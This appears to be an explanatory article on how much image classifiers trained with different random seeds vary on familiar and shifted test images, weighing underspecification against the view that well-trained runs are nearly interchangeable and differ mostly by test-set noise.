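# How much image classifiers that differ only in random seed vary under distribution shift

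## What a random seed changes and how its effect is measured

An image classifier is a computer model that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "goldfish" or "parachute". Engineers train it on labelled photographs, and parts of the training are random, so two runs of the same procedure produce different models. The two models usually score nearly the same on new photographs like those they were trained on. Their scores can differ more on drawings, blurred pictures or objects in odd places, and researchers disagree about what that gap means. This matters in practice because computer vision papers often report the score of a single training run, a habit that Picard (2021) criticised in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* after training thousands of copies of one network.

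### What happens in a training run

Most current classifiers are neural networks, which process an image through a long series of arithmetic operations using millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training usually begins with random weights, so the first predictions are useless. The program computes the network's predictions for a batch of labelled images, measures their error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. It then repeats this with the next batch. One pass through all the training images is called an epoch. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained networks on ImageNet, the field's standard dataset, which has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Each network trained for 100 epochs in batches of 1,024 images, which amounts to roughly 125,000 weight updates.

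A computer makes its random choices with a formula that turns one starting number, the random seed, into a long sequence of random-looking numbers. The same seed always gives the same sequence. In the training of an image classifier it settles three things:

- the initial weights;
- the order of the data, and so which images share a batch;
- the random alterations of the images, which practitioners call data augmentation.

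The alterations are mostly crops and flips. In Jordan's ImageNet training runs, the program cropped each photograph to a random region, resized it, and mirrored some of the results. In his runs on CIFAR-10, a much smaller collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, it shifted images by up to two pixels and also blanked out a 12-pixel square.

A run is one complete training with one seed and everything else held fixed. Ordinary training code uses the same seed for all three kinds of choice, but Jordan wrote a CIFAR-10 program with a separate seed for each. If the augmentation seed is fixed and the order seed varies, the network sees the same altered images in a different sequence. When all three seeds were fixed, his program returned the same network every time.

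Two training runs with the same seed can produce different models unless the software forces a fixed order of operations. Graphics processors split a long sum among many small units and may add the parts in a different order each time. Because the hardware rounds at every step, the order can change the last digits of the result. Studies of "seed" variation usually include this hardware variation as well.

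How much the seed controls also depends on where training starts. Many classifiers are fine-tuned, meaning that they start from a network already trained on other data and are trained further. In Picard's ImageNet experiments, all 50 runs of a given network share the same inherited weights, and the seed affects only the new final layer and the batches. Picard expected this to understate the variation. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common 50-layer network, from scratch with different seeds. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger network called BiT from one shared starting point. Ten of those 30 began with the new weights at zero, ten with weights drawn from a uniform distribution and ten with weights drawn from a bell curve, so the BiT figures mix seed variation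 with a small change in the training recipe.

### Testing on familiar images and testing under shift

Engineers usually test a classifier by its held-out accuracy, which is the share of correct answers on images from the same source as the training images but not used in training. They want to know its accuracy on all images that source could ever supply, but they can't measure that directly, so they estimate it from a finite test set. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, point out that nearly all empirical evaluation in machine learning relies on such estimates. For a test set of 10,000 images, they put the 95% margin of error at one percentage point at most in either direction.

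A model's score on held-out images indicates only how well it will classify future images of the same kind. Distribution shift is a systematic difference between the images a model trained on and those it classifies later. D'Amour and colleagues study its effects with what they call stress tests. Some of these tests alter the ordinary test images, for example by adding noise. Others use new images gathered by a different method or instrument, and others score subgroups of the unaltered images separately.

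The seed literature relies on a handful of test sets, nearly all for models trained on ImageNet.

| Test set | Images used for scoring | Classes | Difference from the training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 50,000 | 1,000 | None intended |
| ImageNet-V2 | 10,000 | 1,000 | New photographs, same recipe |
| ImageNet-C | 50,000 in each of 75 versions | 1,000 | Artificial damage to the image |
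| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 200 | Paintings, toys, embroidery and other renditions |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,000 | 1,000 | Black-and-white sketches |
| ObjectNet | 18,574 of 50,000 | 113 of 313 | Odd backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints |
| Camelyon17 | Part of about 450,000 tissue patches | 2 | A different hospital |

**ImageNet validation** provides the held-out score. Most papers use it as their test set, despite its name. Its makers searched the photo-sharing site Flickr for each class and paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to pick out the images that showed the object. They told the workers to avoid drawings and paintings.

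Recht and colleagues built **ImageNet-V2** by trying to repeat that procedure. They took new Flickr images from a similar period, had workers judge them, and drew ten per class. They made three versions, which differ in how often workers had selected the images. Their main results use MatchedFrequency, the version closest to the original in this respect. Classifiers scored about 12 percentage points lower on MatchedFrequency than on the original set, but about 2 points *higher* on the version made of the images that workers chose most often. Every image in both versions is a correctly labelled photograph, so V2 is hard to classify as either familiar or shifted data. Recht and colleagues attribute the drop to a real difference between the two collections, while Jordan treats V2 as a second sample of the familiar kind. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020)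 cites a later analysis that corrects for a bias in image selection and reduces the drop to 3.6 points. Jordan's usage is reasonable for a study of seeds, as long as readers remember that the match is imperfect.

**ImageNet-C** consists of the validation photographs themselves, damaged by computer. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, wrote 15 corruptions and applied each at five levels of severity:

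- three kinds of noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse);
- four kinds of blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom);
- four weather and light effects (snow, frost, fog and brightness);
- four digital effects (contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression).

Networks are not meant to be trained on these corruptions. The official summary score divides a model's errors on each corruption, summed over the five severities, by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012, and then averages the 15 ratios, so a spread in that score is not a spread in percentage points. D'Amour and colleagues instead report plain accuracy on single corruptions at the highest severity. This is easier to read, but it covers only the harshest conditions and loses the smoothing of an average over all 75 versions.

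**ImageNet-R** and **ImageNet-Sketch** contain renditions of objects, such as drawings, instead of photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-R by searching mainly Flickr for phrases such as "lighthouse cartoon", then had Mechanical Turk workers and graduate students filter the results. They included only 200 classes, partly because renditions of some objects, such as radiators, were harder to find, and partly because workers could hardly tell similar classes apart in cartoons, such as Norwich and Norfolk terriers. A ResNet-50 misclassifies 7.9% of ordinary photographs of those 200 classes and 63.9% of the renditions.

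Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019) built ImageNet-Sketch, described in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, by searching Google Images for "sketch of" followed by the class name, restricting the search to black and white, and removing wrong images by hand. They wanted 50 sketches per class. Where fewer remained, they added flipped and rotated copies, so the set has somewhat fewer than 50,000 independent images. ImageNet-R includes line drawings from an earlier dataset, almost certainly ImageNet-Sketch, so a run's results on the two sets are not wholly independent.

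**ObjectNet**, introduced by Barbu and colleagues in 2019, consists of photographs that Mechanical Turk workers took with a mobile app, varying the background, camera angle and object rotation. According to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022), only 113 of its 313 categories match ImageNet classes, which leaves the 18,574 images in the table. The licence forbids tuning a model on them. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), a reanalysis, points out that many images show several objects, so a classifier may fail because it labels the wrong one. This makes it harder to say what ObjectNet measures, but runs can still be compared because they are all tested on the same images.

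**Camelyon17**, unlike the other datasets, is not based on ImageNet. It contains microscope slides of lymph-node tissue from five Dutch hospitals. In the version included in the WILDS collection of shift benchmarks, the images are small patches cut from the slides, and the classifier decides whether a patch shows tumour. It is trained on patches from three hospitals, and the final test uses patches from another. Staining and scanning vary between hospitals, so this shift arises in medical practice, unlike the shift to sketches or toy lighthouses.

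For ImageNet-R and ObjectNet, a fair held-out comparison uses only validation images from the classes each dataset shares with ImageNet. Otherwise, part of any difference would come from the choice of classes. D'Amour and colleagues restrict the classes this way for ObjectNet.

### Standard deviation and range

Accuracy is a percentage, and differences in accuracy are in percentage points. A drop from 76% to 75% is one percentage point, or about 1.3% of the original score. Some papers use proportions instead, so 0.010 in the tables of D'Amour and colleagues means one percentage point.

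The seed spread is the standard deviation of accuracy across runs that differ only in seed. For *m* runs, the variance is the sum of each run's squared distance from the mean accuracy, divided by *m* − 1, and the standard deviation is its square root. If the scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of runs fall within one standard deviation of the mean, and two runs picked at random differ by about 1.1 standard deviations on average. Jordan often compares variances, which makes differences look larger, because 25 times the variance is five times the spread.

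The range, the best score minus the worst, is more vivid and is often the headline figure. Its serious defect as a measure is that it grows with the number of runs, because another run can widen it but never shrink it. If scores follow a bell curve, the expected range is about 3.1 standard deviations with 10 runs, 4.5 with 50, and 7.7 with 10,000. The measurements of Picard and Jordan follow this pattern closely.

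| Runs that differ in seed | Number of runs | Standard deviation (points) | Range (points) | Range in standard deviations | Bell-curve expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picard, ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 50 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Picard, CIFAR-10, longer training | 500 | 0.20 | 1.27 | 6.4 | 6.1 |
| Picard, CIFAR-10, shorter training | 10,000 | 0.23 | 1.82 | 7.9 | 7.7 |
| Jordan, CIFAR-10, 64 epochs | 60,000 | 0.15 | 1.4 | 9.3 | 8.5 |

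A range is nearly useless for comparing experiments unless the number of runs is reported with it. Picard's CIFAR-10 runs (first row) vary four times as much as his ImageNet runs (third row) by range, but only 2.3 times as much by standard deviation. The rest of the apparent difference comes from having 10,000 runs on CIFAR-10 and 50 on ImageNet. Jordan's runs have a smaller standard deviation than either of Picard's CIFAR-10 experiments, but a wider range than the 500-run experiment.

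The bell curve is only an approximation, though a good one for fully trained networks. When Jordan stopped training after four epochs, far too early, the 60,000 networks had a standard deviation of 0.56 points and a range of 6.6 points, or nearly 12 standard deviations. Such a wide range suggests a tail of unusually bad or good runs.

If results follow a bell curve, an estimated standard deviation is typically off by about 24% with 10 runs, 10% with 50, and 2% with 1,000. D'Amour and colleagues had 50 and 30 runs for their ImageNet models and 10 for their medical ones, while Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet. A doubling of the spread is therefore easy to detect in all but the smallest of these experiments, but most have too few runs to detect a 10% difference.

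Repeated runs get nearly equal scores on held-out images, and researchers interpret this differently. D'Amour and colleagues see underspecification, meaning that one training procedure can produce many models that score about the same on held-out images but behave differently on other images. Jordan argues that the runs are close to interchangeable on images like those in the training set, and that most of the small difference between their scores is noise from using a finite test set.

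## The case that seeds leave robustness undetermined

In the 2022 journal version of their paper, D'Amour and colleagues define a pipeline as the full procedure for training and validating a model. Engineers use validation to decide whether a model is good enough to use, and for an image classifier this usually means measuring held-out accuracy. Underspecification is a property of the whole pipeline, not of any single model.

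An underspecified pipeline can return many models with equal held-out accuracy, and the seed determines which one an engineer gets from a single run. Some of these models may classify blurred photographs well and others badly, but the pipeline tests only held-out accuracy, so it does not favour the better ones. D'Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, describe this as a gap between the requirements practitioners have in mind and those the pipeline enforces. A pipeline may be able to return a robust model, but unless someone tests for robustness, whether it does depends on the initial weights, the order of the data or the hardware.

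D'Amour and colleagues object to the common practice of treating models as equivalent because their held-out scores match. Their objection is about what held-out accuracy can guarantee, and it applies even when the data and code contain no mistakes and the models are good.

### Two ways to fail under shift

Researchers already had another explanation for poor performance on unfamiliar images, which D'Amour and colleagues call a structural mismatch or conflict between training and use. *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) gives an example that helps distinguish it from underspecification. Photographs of birds mostly have natural backgrounds and those of cars mostly show streets, so a classifier can label the training images by either the object's shape or the background. Only the shape will still work for a bird on a street.

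Suppose many of the birds are small or half hidden, so the background predicts the label better than the shape does. Training then rewards using the background, and every well-trained run should learn to rely on it. All the runs would then fail in the same way on the bird in the street. In this situation, called structural conflict, a more robust classifier would have to give up some held-out accuracy, because it would ignore a clue that helps on familiar images.

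Now suppose that shape and background predict the label equally well. Held-out accuracy then gives no reason to prefer either, so one run may rely on shape and another on background. The two resulting models score the same on familiar photographs but differently on the street scene. This is called underspecification. In this case, adding the right requirement to the pipeline can make a model robust without lowering its held-out accuracy.

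A low score on shifted images from a single training run fits either of the two explanations. Repeated runs with different seeds can distinguish them, at least in principle, which is why D'Amour and colleagues built their experiments around the seed. They wanted a change to the pipeline that made no practical difference to the held-out score and that no engineer would regard as a design decision. If such a change alters how the model handles blur, the pipeline has not determined that behavior.

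The same model can have some failures that occur in every run and others that depend on the seed. A classifier may lose 30 points of accuracy on corrupted images in every run, and another point or two in only some runs. The spread across seeds has to be judged against the drop that all runs share.

### What would count as evidence

D'Amour and colleagues look for three things when they compare runs on a stress test.

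- **Magnitude.** The runs should vary more on the stress test than on held-out images. Otherwise the stress test reveals nothing that the usual score had hidden.
- **Unpredictability.** Held-out accuracy should be a poor guide to which runs do well on the stress test. If the best run on familiar images were also reliably the best on corrupted ones, an engineer could simply keep the run with the highest held-out score.
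- **Systematic difference.** The runs should differ in some consistent way, and not merely by a scatter of lucky and unlucky guesses on individual images.

The magnitude test is the easiest to pass and to misread, because scores can scatter more just because a test set is harder or smaller. The unpredictability test is also weak when held-out scores barely differ. Their ranking may then be mostly noise, and a noisy ranking predicts nothing well, whether or not the models really differ. The argument therefore depends largely on evidence of systematic difference.

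### The ImageNet experiment

The experiment used the 50 ResNet-50 networks trained from scratch and the 30 fine-tuned copies of BiT, a model pretrained on JFT-300M, Google's collection of 300 million images. D'Amour and Heller report a similar pattern of variation in both groups. Without BiT, the result could be attributed to a small network and a small dataset.

D'Amour and colleagues tested every run on the ordinary ImageNet validation images, on four of ImageNet-C's corruptions (pixelation, contrast, motion blur and brightness) and on ObjectNet.

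| Measurement | Familiar images | Shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Seed spread on the most variable corruption, relative to held-out spread | 1 | About 22 |
| Seed spread on ObjectNet, ResNet-50, relative to held-out spread | 1 | About 2 |
| Seed spread on ObjectNet, BiT, relative to held-out spread | 1 | About 5 |
| Permutation test, p-value (ImageNet and ObjectNet) | 0.203 | 0.002 |
| Pairwise disagreement, ResNet-50 (ImageNet and ObjectNet) | 16% | 51% |

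The spread was wider under shift in each of these comparisons, so the experiment passes the test of magnitude. The two ObjectNet ratios use the held-out spread on only the shared classes, which have about 5,650 validation images, compared with more than 18,000 in ObjectNet. Scores on a smaller test set are noisier, which would inflate the held-out spread and make these ratios, if anything, too low.

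The results on unpredictability are less one-sided. D'Amour and Heller plot each run as a line across the tests and highlight one arbitrary run, whose position shifts from test to test. They take this as a sign that a good score on one test may not indicate a good score on another. But across the BiT runs, held-out accuracy and ObjectNet accuracy had a moderate rank correlation of 0.47. A rank correlation is 1 when two tests put the runs in the same order, 0 when the two orders are unrelated, and −1 when one order is the reverse of the other. An engineer who kept the BiT run with the best held-out score would on average have done better on ObjectNet than one who picked a run at random.

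With 30 runs, a 95% interval around the 0.47 correlation extends from roughly 0.1 to 0.7. The BiT runs also mix three kinds of starting weights. If one kind produced models that were slightly better on everything, the 30 runs would show a correlation even if held-out accuracy predicted nothing among runs with the same kind of weights. The same mixture may inflate the fivefold ratio for BiT. The ResNet-50 runs don't have this problem.

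The permutation test checks whether the models differ systematically by shuffling the results among them many times and counting how often the shuffled results vary as much as the real ones. On ObjectNet the p-value was 0.002, so shuffling would produce variation this large about twice in a thousand attempts. On ImageNet it was 0.203, or about one attempt in five. D'Amour and colleagues thus found clear evidence that the models differ on ObjectNet and no clear evidence that they differ on the familiar photographs of ImageNet.

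This is probably the best evidence in the experiment, because it addresses the objection that runs differ only by luck on a finite set of images. It doesn't show that the difference is large, since a small but consistent difference can give a very low p-value. The ObjectNet spread for ResNet-50 was only about twice the held-out spread. The p-value of 0.203 on ImageNet also doesn't prove that the runs are identical there, only that the test did not detect a difference.

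The disagreement rates describe individual images, not total scores. Two ResNet-50 runs gave different labels to 16% of ImageNet images on average and to 51% of ObjectNet images. On ImageNet, that means two runs would disagree on about 8,000 of the 50,000 validation images. Picard's measurements of the same network suggest that their total numbers of correct answers would typically differ by fewer than 100. Nearly all the disagreements therefore cancel out in the totals or involve two wrong answers.

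Much of the rise in disagreement from 16% to 51% would occur even if the seed had no effect on robustness. Two models can disagree on an image only if at least one is wrong, and if both are wrong, they can give different labels out of hundreds of incorrect ones. Disagreement therefore rises as a test gets harder. These disagreements matter to a hospital or factory that depends on particular predictions, but they don't show that one run is more robust than another. Two runs could disagree on half the images in ObjectNet and still have the same accuracy.

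### How large the effect is

D'Amour and colleagues describe the extra variation as "an order of magnitude" in their main text and as "orders of magnitude" in a figure caption. D'Amour and Heller use the plural again for some of the ImageNet-C tests in their 2021 summary. The plural is an exaggeration, because two orders of magnitude is a factor of 100 and the largest ratio in the paper's table is about 22. It would be accurate for variances, since 22 squared is 484, but the caption is about accuracies measured in standard deviations.

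A factor of 22 is still large. Picard found a seed spread of 0.10 points for ResNet-50. Multiplied by 22, that spread would be 2.2 points, and the best and worst of 50 runs would be expected to differ by about 10 points. This gap would exceed many of the improvements that researchers publish for new methods.

But the figure is for the most variable of four corruptions, all at top severity. It doesn't show how much the runs would differ on light blur or mild noise, which a deployed classifier would presumably encounter more often.

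ObjectNet's photographs are uncorrupted, which makes it closer to ordinary use, and there the factor was about 2 for the network trained from scratch. Readers who remember only the caption will greatly overestimate how much changing the seed affects a classifier's results on unusual scenes.

None of these ratios separates the true spread across seeds from test-set noise either. Jordan proved that the variance of test accuracy across runs overestimates, on average, the variance of their true error rates. His result concerns images from the training distribution, but finite test sets of shifted images also inflate the measured variance.

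D'Amour and colleagues found related patterns in other models, including models for retinal scans and skin photographs, language models, and models that make predictions from medical records. They also supported the argument with a mathematical analysis of a simplified network. Because related patterns appear in such varied models, the ImageNet result is unlikely to be an accident of one architecture, though this doesn't change how small or large the ImageNet effect is.

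### Measurements from 2026

The ImageNet experiment dates from 2020, and nobody appears to have repeated it on a similar scale with an image classifier from 2025 or 2026. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), which proposes a training method to make classifiers more robust to corrupted images, reports results from a smaller set of runs, eight seeds of ResNet-18, that show the same pattern.

| Run (lowest ImageNet-C score first) | ImageNet-C (%) | ImageNetV2-C (%) | ImageNet (%) |
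|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.2 | 25.8 | 68.5 |
| 3 | 34.9 | 26.3 | 68.2 |
| 6 | 35.0 | 26.4 | 68.2 |
| 2 | 35.1 | 26.5 | 68.4 |
| 4 | 35.3 | 26.6 | 68.5 |
| 5 | 35.4 | 26.6 | 68.3 |
| 7 | 35.8 | 27.0 | 68.2 |
| 8 | 37.6 | 28.9 | 68.5 |
| Standard deviation (points) | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.14 |

The spread in accuracy across seeds is about seven times as large on ImageNet-C as on ordinary images. Runs 1 and 8 both have a held-out accuracy of 68.5%, so an engineer could not choose between them on that measure alone, yet they are the worst and the best of the eight runs on corrupted images, 3.4 points apart.

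The eight runs rank in the same order on ImageNetV2-C, a corrupted version of ImageNet-V2, as on ImageNet-C, apart from a tie between runs 4 and 5. This makes the example more persuasive, because luck with particular photographs should not have produced such a similar order on a separate collection. The corruptions are presumably the same in both, so the agreement suggests that the runs differ consistently in how they handle this kind of damage, not in robustness generally.

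However, the sample is only eight runs, and the result depends heavily on run 8. Without it, the spread on ImageNet-C falls from 1.00 to 0.50 points, which is about 3.6 times the held-out spread. All eight runs also used the proposed method, so the figures may not carry over to standard training. *Suppress and Diversify* interprets the table as evidence of stability, because every seed beats the ordinary network's 32.9%. That reading is fair for the paper's purpose, but the gain ranges from 1.3 to 4.7 points depending on the seed.

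The eight runs lose about 33 points on average between ImageNet and ImageNet-C, and the gap between the best and worst runs is 3.4 points, roughly a tenth of that loss. Most of the loss is common to all the runs, as one would expect from structural conflict or simply from images that are harder to recognise. Underspecification explains why some runs fail somewhat less than others, but little of the loss they share.

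A more extreme case comes from speech recognition. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a speech model six times on 460 hours of recordings from the LibriSpeech collection, changing only the seed. On held-out LibriSpeech recordings, the word error rate (mistakes as a percentage of the words spoken) varied by 0.04 points across the six runs. On Common Voice, a different collection, it varied by 8.57 points, about 200 times as much, and the run with the best held-out LibriSpeech score did worst.

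Error rates vary more when a test is difficult, so Ginjala and colleagues divided the standard deviation on each test by the average error. The result was 1.1% on easy LibriSpeech recordings, 4.7% on hard ones and 18.6% on Common Voice. They attribute part of the increase to difficulty and most of it to the change of source. D'Amour and colleagues compared familiar photographs with severely damaged ones, which are both harder and less familiar. Testing on familiar but difficult photographs would help separate the two effects.

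The speech result rests on six runs, and a repeat with a model four times as large gave a smaller contrast, 0.06 points against 2.66 across three runs. The result supports the general mechanism but doesn't show how much image classifiers vary. The same applies to *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026), which reports a standard deviation of 28.8% across ten seeds. Certified robustness is the share of inputs for which someone can prove that no sufficiently small alteration will change the model's answer. A model could do badly on that measure and still recognise sketches or photographs taken in fog.

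### What seeds leave unexplored

Some later work treats underspecification and seed variation as nearly the same thing. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra, 2025) represents underspecification as extra variance between runs in simulated comparisons of medical imaging models. The size of that variance comes from studies with test sets of 16 to 188 cases, where test-set noise must be considerable. Sanchez and colleagues acknowledge that the overall variation would probably shrink on larger test sets, and they call for a large experiment to measure it.

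The original concept of underspecification covers all the models that a pipeline could accept, while a set of seeds samples only those that ordinary training tends to produce. Teney and colleagues define the degree of underspecification in this broader sense as the volume of *H′* divided by the volume of *H*. Here *H* is the set of models given by every possible setting of a network's weights, and *H′* is the largest subset of *H* whose members all have training and validation errors below small thresholds, yet make different predictions on shifted data.

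The definition is an idealisation. It applies to tasks with two possible labels and requires every pair of models in *H′* to disagree on almost all shifted inputs. With only two labels, three models can't all disagree with one another, so at most two could meet the condition literally. The definition is useful because it distinguishes the acceptable models that exist from the ones training usually finds.

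Teney and colleagues report that different initial weights do not always produce significantly different models. They therefore trained groups of models with two added penalties, one that pushes each model to respond to different image features and one that keeps those features realistic. These models learned useful features that standard training had missed, and some did better under distribution shift.

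A narrow seed spread is thus weak evidence that held-out accuracy guarantees robustness. Every run may have produced a classifier that relies on the background instead of the bird because training favours simple or prominent cues, even though an equally accurate classifier based on shape exists. However, an engineer using the ordinary pipeline would almost never get a model that appears only under a special penalty. Such models therefore matter much less than the seed spread when estimating how much a published robustness score might change if the training were repeated.

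## The case that training runs are nearly interchangeable

In 2021 Picard measured how much a seed can change a published score and found the result worrying. The best of his 10,000 short CIFAR-10 runs, which took 30 seconds each, was 1.82 percentage points more accurate than the worst. On ImageNet he fine-tuned two pretrained versions of ResNet-50 and a pretrained vision transformer, a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of patches, with 50 seeds each. Across seeds, the three networks' accuracies had standard deviations of 0.08 to 0.11 points and ranges of 0.37 to 0.46, which Picard rounds to about 0.5.

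These numbers look small, but Picard pointed out that computer vision researchers widely regard a half-point gain on ImageNet as significant enough to argue for publication at a selective conference. He also suspected that researchers search for lucky seeds without meaning to. They adjust a model many times before submitting it, and even a useless adjustment gives them another draw of the random choices. Major vision conferences receive more than 10,000 submissions a year, and high scores impress reviewers.

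Picard concluded that some seeds are intrinsically better than others. He based this on 500 longer CIFAR-10 runs, in which average accuracy stopped rising after about 25 epochs but the spread did not shrink. But the spread would also persist if the leading runs happened to get a few more of the 10,000 test images right and would lose their lead on a different 10,000. Distinguishing these explanations requires testing the runs on a second set of images.

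### Lucky seeds on a second set of images

In a 2024 ICLR paper, Jordan split the CIFAR-10 test set into two halves of 5,000 images and scored 60,000 fully trained networks on both. The top quarter of networks on the first half scored 0.02 percentage points above average on the second. If the scores follow a bell curve, those networks were about 0.27 points above average on the first half, so more than 90% of their lead disappeared. The best network on the first half did no better than average on the second.

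Someone could still raise a published accuracy by picking the best of many seeds. Jordan's networks classified 94.42% of the full test set correctly on average, and the luckiest classified more than 95%, making over a tenth fewer errors. Almost none of that improvement would remain on new photographs of the same kind, so for standard CIFAR-10 training, Jordan considers it useless to train many copies and keep the best.

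The result applies to accuracy and may not hold for other measures. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* reports a 3.1% correlation between the two sets of scores in Jordan's experiment. For certified robustness, it reports correlations of 96.3% and 45.5% between test sets, so a seed that does well on one set often does well on another, but the two values are too far apart to support a general rule.

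### Independent errors

Jordan's explanation is that, across fully trained runs, errors on different images are approximately independent. Knowing that a run misclassified one image barely helps predict whether it misclassified another.

He illustrates this with two test images. Of his 60,000 networks, 36.2% classified the first correctly and 60.7% the second. If the two results are unrelated, the share that gets both right should be the product of these figures, 21.97%. The actual share was 21.83%, a difference small enough to be chance. If some runs were better classifiers in general, they would tend to get both images right, and the share would be higher than the product.

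The same reasoning extends to the whole test set. Jordan measured the fraction of runs that classified each of the 10,000 images correctly, then calculated how much total scores would vary between runs if each image were an independent coin toss with that probability of being classified correctly. The predicted standard deviation was 0.145 percentage points, and the observed one was 0.149.

He also checked all of the nearly 50 million pairs of test images. The share of runs that were right on both images differed from the prediction by more than 2 percentage points in only five pairs. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because tiny dependencies add up over so many pairs. If the share exceeded the prediction by an average of 0.01 points per pair, the runs' accuracies on an unlimited supply of images would have a standard deviation of 1 point. The small gap between 0.145 and 0.149 is more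 informative because it reflects all the pairs together.

### From the observed spread to the true spread

Jordan used this gap to estimate the true spread. The derivation has four steps.

1. Take one image, and let *p* be the share of runs that classify it correctly. If a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the variance of the result across runs is *p*(1 − *p*). This is 0.25 when half the runs are right, and zero when all of them are right or all are wrong.
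2. A run's accuracy is the average of its results on *n* images. The variance of that average has two parts. Single images contribute the sum of all the *p*(1 − *p*) values divided by *n*². Pairs of images contribute their average covariance multiplied by (*n* − 1)/*n*. The covariance of a pair is the share of runs that get both images right, minus the share that independent errors would predict.
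3. As the test set grows, the contribution of single images shrinks towards zero, because it is a sum of *n* terms divided by *n*². The contribution of pairs does not shrink. On an unlimited supply of images, the variance therefore equals the average covariance.
4. Rearranging the expression in step 2 gives an estimate of that average covariance:

true variance = *n*/(*n* − 1) × [observed variance − (sum of all *p*(1 − *p*))/*n*²]

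The true spread is the square root of the result.

A test set of two images is enough to see how the formula works. Suppose two training procedures, X and Y, each have four equally likely outcomes.

| Outcome | X, image 1 | X, image 2 | X, accuracy | Y, image 1 | Y, image 2 | Y, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | Right | 100% | Right | Right | 100% |
| 2 | Right | Right | 100% | Right | Wrong | 50% |
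| 3 | Wrong | Wrong | 0% | Wrong | Right | 50% |
| 4 | Wrong | Wrong | 0% | Wrong | Wrong | 0% |

Under both procedures, half the runs get each image right, so single images contribute (0.25 + 0.25)/4 = 0.125 to the variance. For X, the observed variance is 0.25, so the formula gives a true variance of 2 × (0.25 − 0.125) = 0.25. The true spread is therefore 0.5, or 50 percentage points, so X produces both good and bad classifiers. For Y, the observed variance is 0.125, so the formula gives zero, and the runs differ only by luck on these two images.

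In Jordan's full 64-epoch training, the observed variance between runs is 0.149², or 0.0222, of which single images contribute 0.145², or 0.0210. The difference is 0.0012, and its square root is about 0.034 points. Jordan reports 0.033, presumably from unrounded figures. Test-set noise therefore accounts for about 95% of the variance between his runs.

The formula subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so estimating the spread accurately takes very many runs. With 60,000 runs, chance would typically shift the estimate by about 0.002 points. With 50 runs, as in Picard's ImageNet experiments, the observed variance would be uncertain by about 20%, and the true spread could be anything from zero to about 0.1 points.

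Jordan's two results don't match exactly. A true spread of 0.033 points should give the top quarter of runs an advantage of less than 0.01 points on the second half of the test set, but he reports 0.02. Either advantage is negligible for anyone choosing a model.

He found nearly the same value on ImageNet, where 1,000 runs of ResNet-18 had an observed spread of 0.118 points on the validation images and an estimated true spread of 0.034. Picard's ImageNet spreads of about 0.1 points are close to the observed figure, so they are probably mostly test-set noise too, although his networks started from pretrained weights.

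Test-set noise of this kind is hard to avoid. Jordan traces it to a regularity that Jiang and colleagues described in 2021: among the images that 30% to 40% of runs label "cat", about 30% to 40% are cats. If a training procedure makes errors and has this property, its runs must disagree on some images, so each run's score depends partly on chance. Jordan proved that for two-class tasks, the variance of the test score is then approximately the average error rate divided by 2*n*, where *n* is the number of test images. For example, an error rate of 2% on 10,000 images gives a standard deviation of 0.1 points even if every run is equally good. He tested the formula on 511 two-class tasks made by regrouping the CIFAR-10 classes, and it predicted the measured spreads almost perfectly.

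Runs with equal accuracy can still classify individual images differently. When Jordan trained for 128 epochs, two runs with different seeds predicted different labels for 5.19% of the CIFAR-10 test images on average.

### Runs that do differ in quality

Jordan's method does find real differences when training stops early. After four epochs, the observed spread was 0.56 points, while independent errors would have produced 0.22. The estimated true spread was 0.52 points, about 16 times the value for full training. In these short runs, a network that did well on one half of the test set also tended to do well on the other.

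Training settings also affect how much runs vary. When Jordan doubled the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, from its best value of 0.5 to 1.0, the observed spread rose only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but the estimated true variance rose fivefold. In another experiment, he reduced average accuracy to about 87.5% either by removing 80% of the training images or by switching off the random alterations. The runs without alterations had 3.5 times the variance of the runs with fewer images, so average accuracy alone does not determine how much runs vary.

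Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, analysed training runs that were far from interchangeable. They rescored 1,000 copies of a small CIFAR-10 network from a public collection released in 2022. The copies differ only in seed and average just 48.7% accuracy. The standard deviation of their accuracy was 1.36 points, and the worst run scored 8 points below the median. Test-set noise alone would produce a standard deviation of at most about 0.5 points, so the true standard deviation between runs is at least 1.26 points, nearly 40 times Jordan's figure. A minority of seeds produced much worse solutions than the rest.

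Fine-tuning can also be unstable. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of the language model BERT 1,000 times each on the task of judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. He estimated a true spread of 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger one. Trying several seeds and keeping the best would make sense for the larger model.

The evidence for interchangeable runs comes from well-tuned networks that trained to completion. Jordan's networks, with 9 and 18 layers, are small by current standards. No one appears to have made a comparable measurement on a leading image classifier from 2025 or 2026, so it is uncertain whether his figures apply to the largest current models.

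### The linear trend across models

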